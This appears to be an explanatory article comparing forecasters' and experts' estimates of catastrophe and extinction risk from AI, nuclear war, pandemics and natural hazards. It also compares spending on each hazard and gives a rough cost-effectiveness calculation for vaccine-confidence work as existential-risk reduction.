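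| Hazard | Catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, experts on that hazard | Existential catastrophe by about 2120, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Pandemics | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Climate change | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | 0.1% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | Not included | 0.01% |

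The superforecasters ranked pandemics below both AI and nuclear war, while the experts and Ord ranked them second, behind AI. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about six times the risk from pandemics, while Ord put it at a thirtieth. The superforecasters' figures for catastrophe are much closer together, so the ranking depends partly on whether the question is about mass death or extinction.

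Estimates of such small probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* discuss a survey of the public in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but the tournament did not test this.

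The ranking reflects opinion in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Newer surveys have mostly covered one hazard at a time. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the risk of human extinction or similarly severe loss of control, and the median answers ranged from 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the wording. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median nuclear expert gave a 4.5 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths by 2045, while the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. These questions differ too much in date and severity to be combined into a new ranking.

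Some of the tournament's pandemic forecasts can soon be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute says both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. The 2026 Ebola outbreak, with more than 6,200 deaths so far, could become one of them. The final count of such emergencies will show whether the forecasters judged serious outbreaks well, but it will provide little evidence about extinction risk.

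In a study of Australia, Jessica Graham and colleagues estimated the loss from pandemic risk at about US$4.45 billion and from nuclear war at US$3.58 billion, as reported by Tseng, Chen and Hwang in *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025). The pandemic figure is about a quarter higher, but uncertainty about either probability could easily reverse the order. In an earlier rough estimate, Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian advocacy group, multiplied each hazard's probability by its death toll and found that most of the country's risk comes from catastrophic hazards. The two estimates are not fully independent, because one of Graham's co-authors, Greg Sadler, leads that group.

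The comparison should consider current spending as well as the size of each risk, because a dollar usually does more in a neglected field. Tseng and colleagues cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while companies spent billions on making AI more capable. The table compares this with spending on other hazards, including the Climate Policy Initiative's figure for climate finance. Because the figures come from different years and cover different things, only the largest differences are informative.

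| Hazard | Yearly spending | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | $1.9 trillion (2023) | Worldwide investment in cutting emissions and adapting |
| Pandemics | Almost $13 billion (2017) | US federal programmes related to health security |
| Asteroids | More than $250 million (2025 request) | NASA's planetary defence programme |
| AI | About $50 million (2020) | Worldwide work on catastrophic risks |
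| Nuclear war | Roughly $50 million (about 2020) | Private foundations only |

AI companies and governments have expanded their safety work since 2020, but they do not publish a comparable total. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private donors on nuclear risk, has since left the field. The pandemic figure overstates the funding for the worst cases. Shulman and Thornley put American biosecurity spending at about $3 billion in 2019 and consider much of it unsuited to the most extreme threats. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that in 2017 the unit that supports the treaty banning biological weapons had three staff and less than $1 million a year. The equivalent organisation for chemical weapons had about $77 million.

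The tournament's participants also considered how neglected each risk was. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 between risks. When superforecasters allocated $50 billion as if nobody were already spending anything, their final answers put nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they thought nuclear war deserved more in total but saw AI as underfunded at the margin.

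The hazards also differ in how much money can achieve. Astronomers can find and track dangerous asteroids, and in 2022 NASA showed that a spacecraft can change an asteroid's path. But Tseng and colleagues put the yearly chance of an extinction-level impact at about 1 in 100 million or less, so there is little risk to remove. Taking nuclear missiles off high alert would cost little, but rival governments would have to agree to it. AI safety researchers do not yet know which of their methods will work on much more capable systems. Respirators, clean air and vaccines are better understood, and smaller pandemics give people a chance to test and improve them. That makes pandemic preparedness one of the safer investments, though perhaps not the one that reduces existential risk most.

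The risks overlap, so donors do not have to treat these fields as wholly separate. Participants in the tournament listed biological weapons among the ways an AI system might kill most people, so adding the estimates for AI and biological weapons could count the same disaster twice. A war between great powers could lead to both nuclear and biological attacks, and climate change can make spillover more likely. Some defences overlap too. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would hinder a human attacker or an AI system, and refuges and emergency food supplies could help after a pandemic, a nuclear war or an asteroid impact.

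### Vaccine confidence as existential-risk work

There seems to be no published estimate of how much improving vaccine confidence would reduce existential risk, perhaps because few people work on both subjects. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* observes that existential risks remain largely outside mainstream public health. A rough calculation can still show what an estimate would depend on.

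The near-term benefit is easier to estimate. In Sweden in 2021, cash payments cost about $430 for each additional person vaccinated. Watson and colleagues' results imply one life saved for every 280 doses worldwide, and Ioannidis and colleagues' imply one for every 5,400. If each additional person had two doses and the average benefit:

cost per life saved = $430 × 140 = about $60,000

cost per life saved = $430 × 2,700 = about $1.2 million

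The trial's participants were under 50, so paying them would actually have saved fewer lives, while paying older people would have saved more. Payments also work mainly on people who are already willing to be vaccinated, and nobody has measured what it costs per vaccination to persuade the rest. Even so, both figures are far below the $7 million at which Shulman and Thornley value an American life, though far above the several thousand dollars it costs the best global health charities to save a life.

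Raising uptake would be worth much more in a deadlier pandemic. If the disease were 20 times as deadly and the vaccine worked just as well, the cost per life saved would fall to between $3,000 and $58,000.

Vaccine refusal could hardly cause human extinction. If an effective vaccine existed and only 1 per cent of humanity took it in time, about 80 million people would be protected. For fewer than 5,000 people to survive, the vaccine would have to fail, arrive too late or reach almost nobody, and greater public confidence in vaccines would not fix any of these problems. Refusal is more likely to matter in a pandemic that threatens civilisation but not human survival, because a society might keep its power stations and farms running if 80 per cent of people were vaccinated, but not if only 50 per cent were.

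The share of existential risk that a confidence programme removes is then roughly:

v × h × d

Here v is the share of existential pandemics in which an effective vaccine arrives in time, h is the share of those in which refusal makes the difference between recovery and permanent collapse, and d is the share of those that the programme would prevent. There are no data for any of the three. For illustration, suppose they are 20, 5 and 10 per cent:

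0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

At $1 billion a year, the programme would cost $100 billion over a century, or $1 trillion for each 1 per cent of existential pandemic risk removed. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's equivalent estimate for health systems is $250 billion. If humanity would otherwise last another five centuries, the programme would cost about $600 per life-year with Ord's risk estimate of 1 in 30, and $200,000 with a risk of 1 in 10,000.

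On these guesses, confidence work is a quarter as cost-effective as the health systems at reducing existential risk. The two would be equal if refusal determined the outcome in 20 per cent of the relevant cases instead of 5. If an effective vaccine arrived in time in only 2 per cent of existential pandemics, confidence work would be one fortieth as cost-effective. Donors who mainly want to prevent the worst outcomes would therefore probably do better to fund defences that work before a vaccine exists.

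The calculation covers only the effect on vaccination. Trust could matter more through its effect on other precautions, which could help even when v is zero. But a campaign about vaccines might not make people more willing to take other precautions, and there is little evidence on whether trust, once built, would last until a pandemic decades later.
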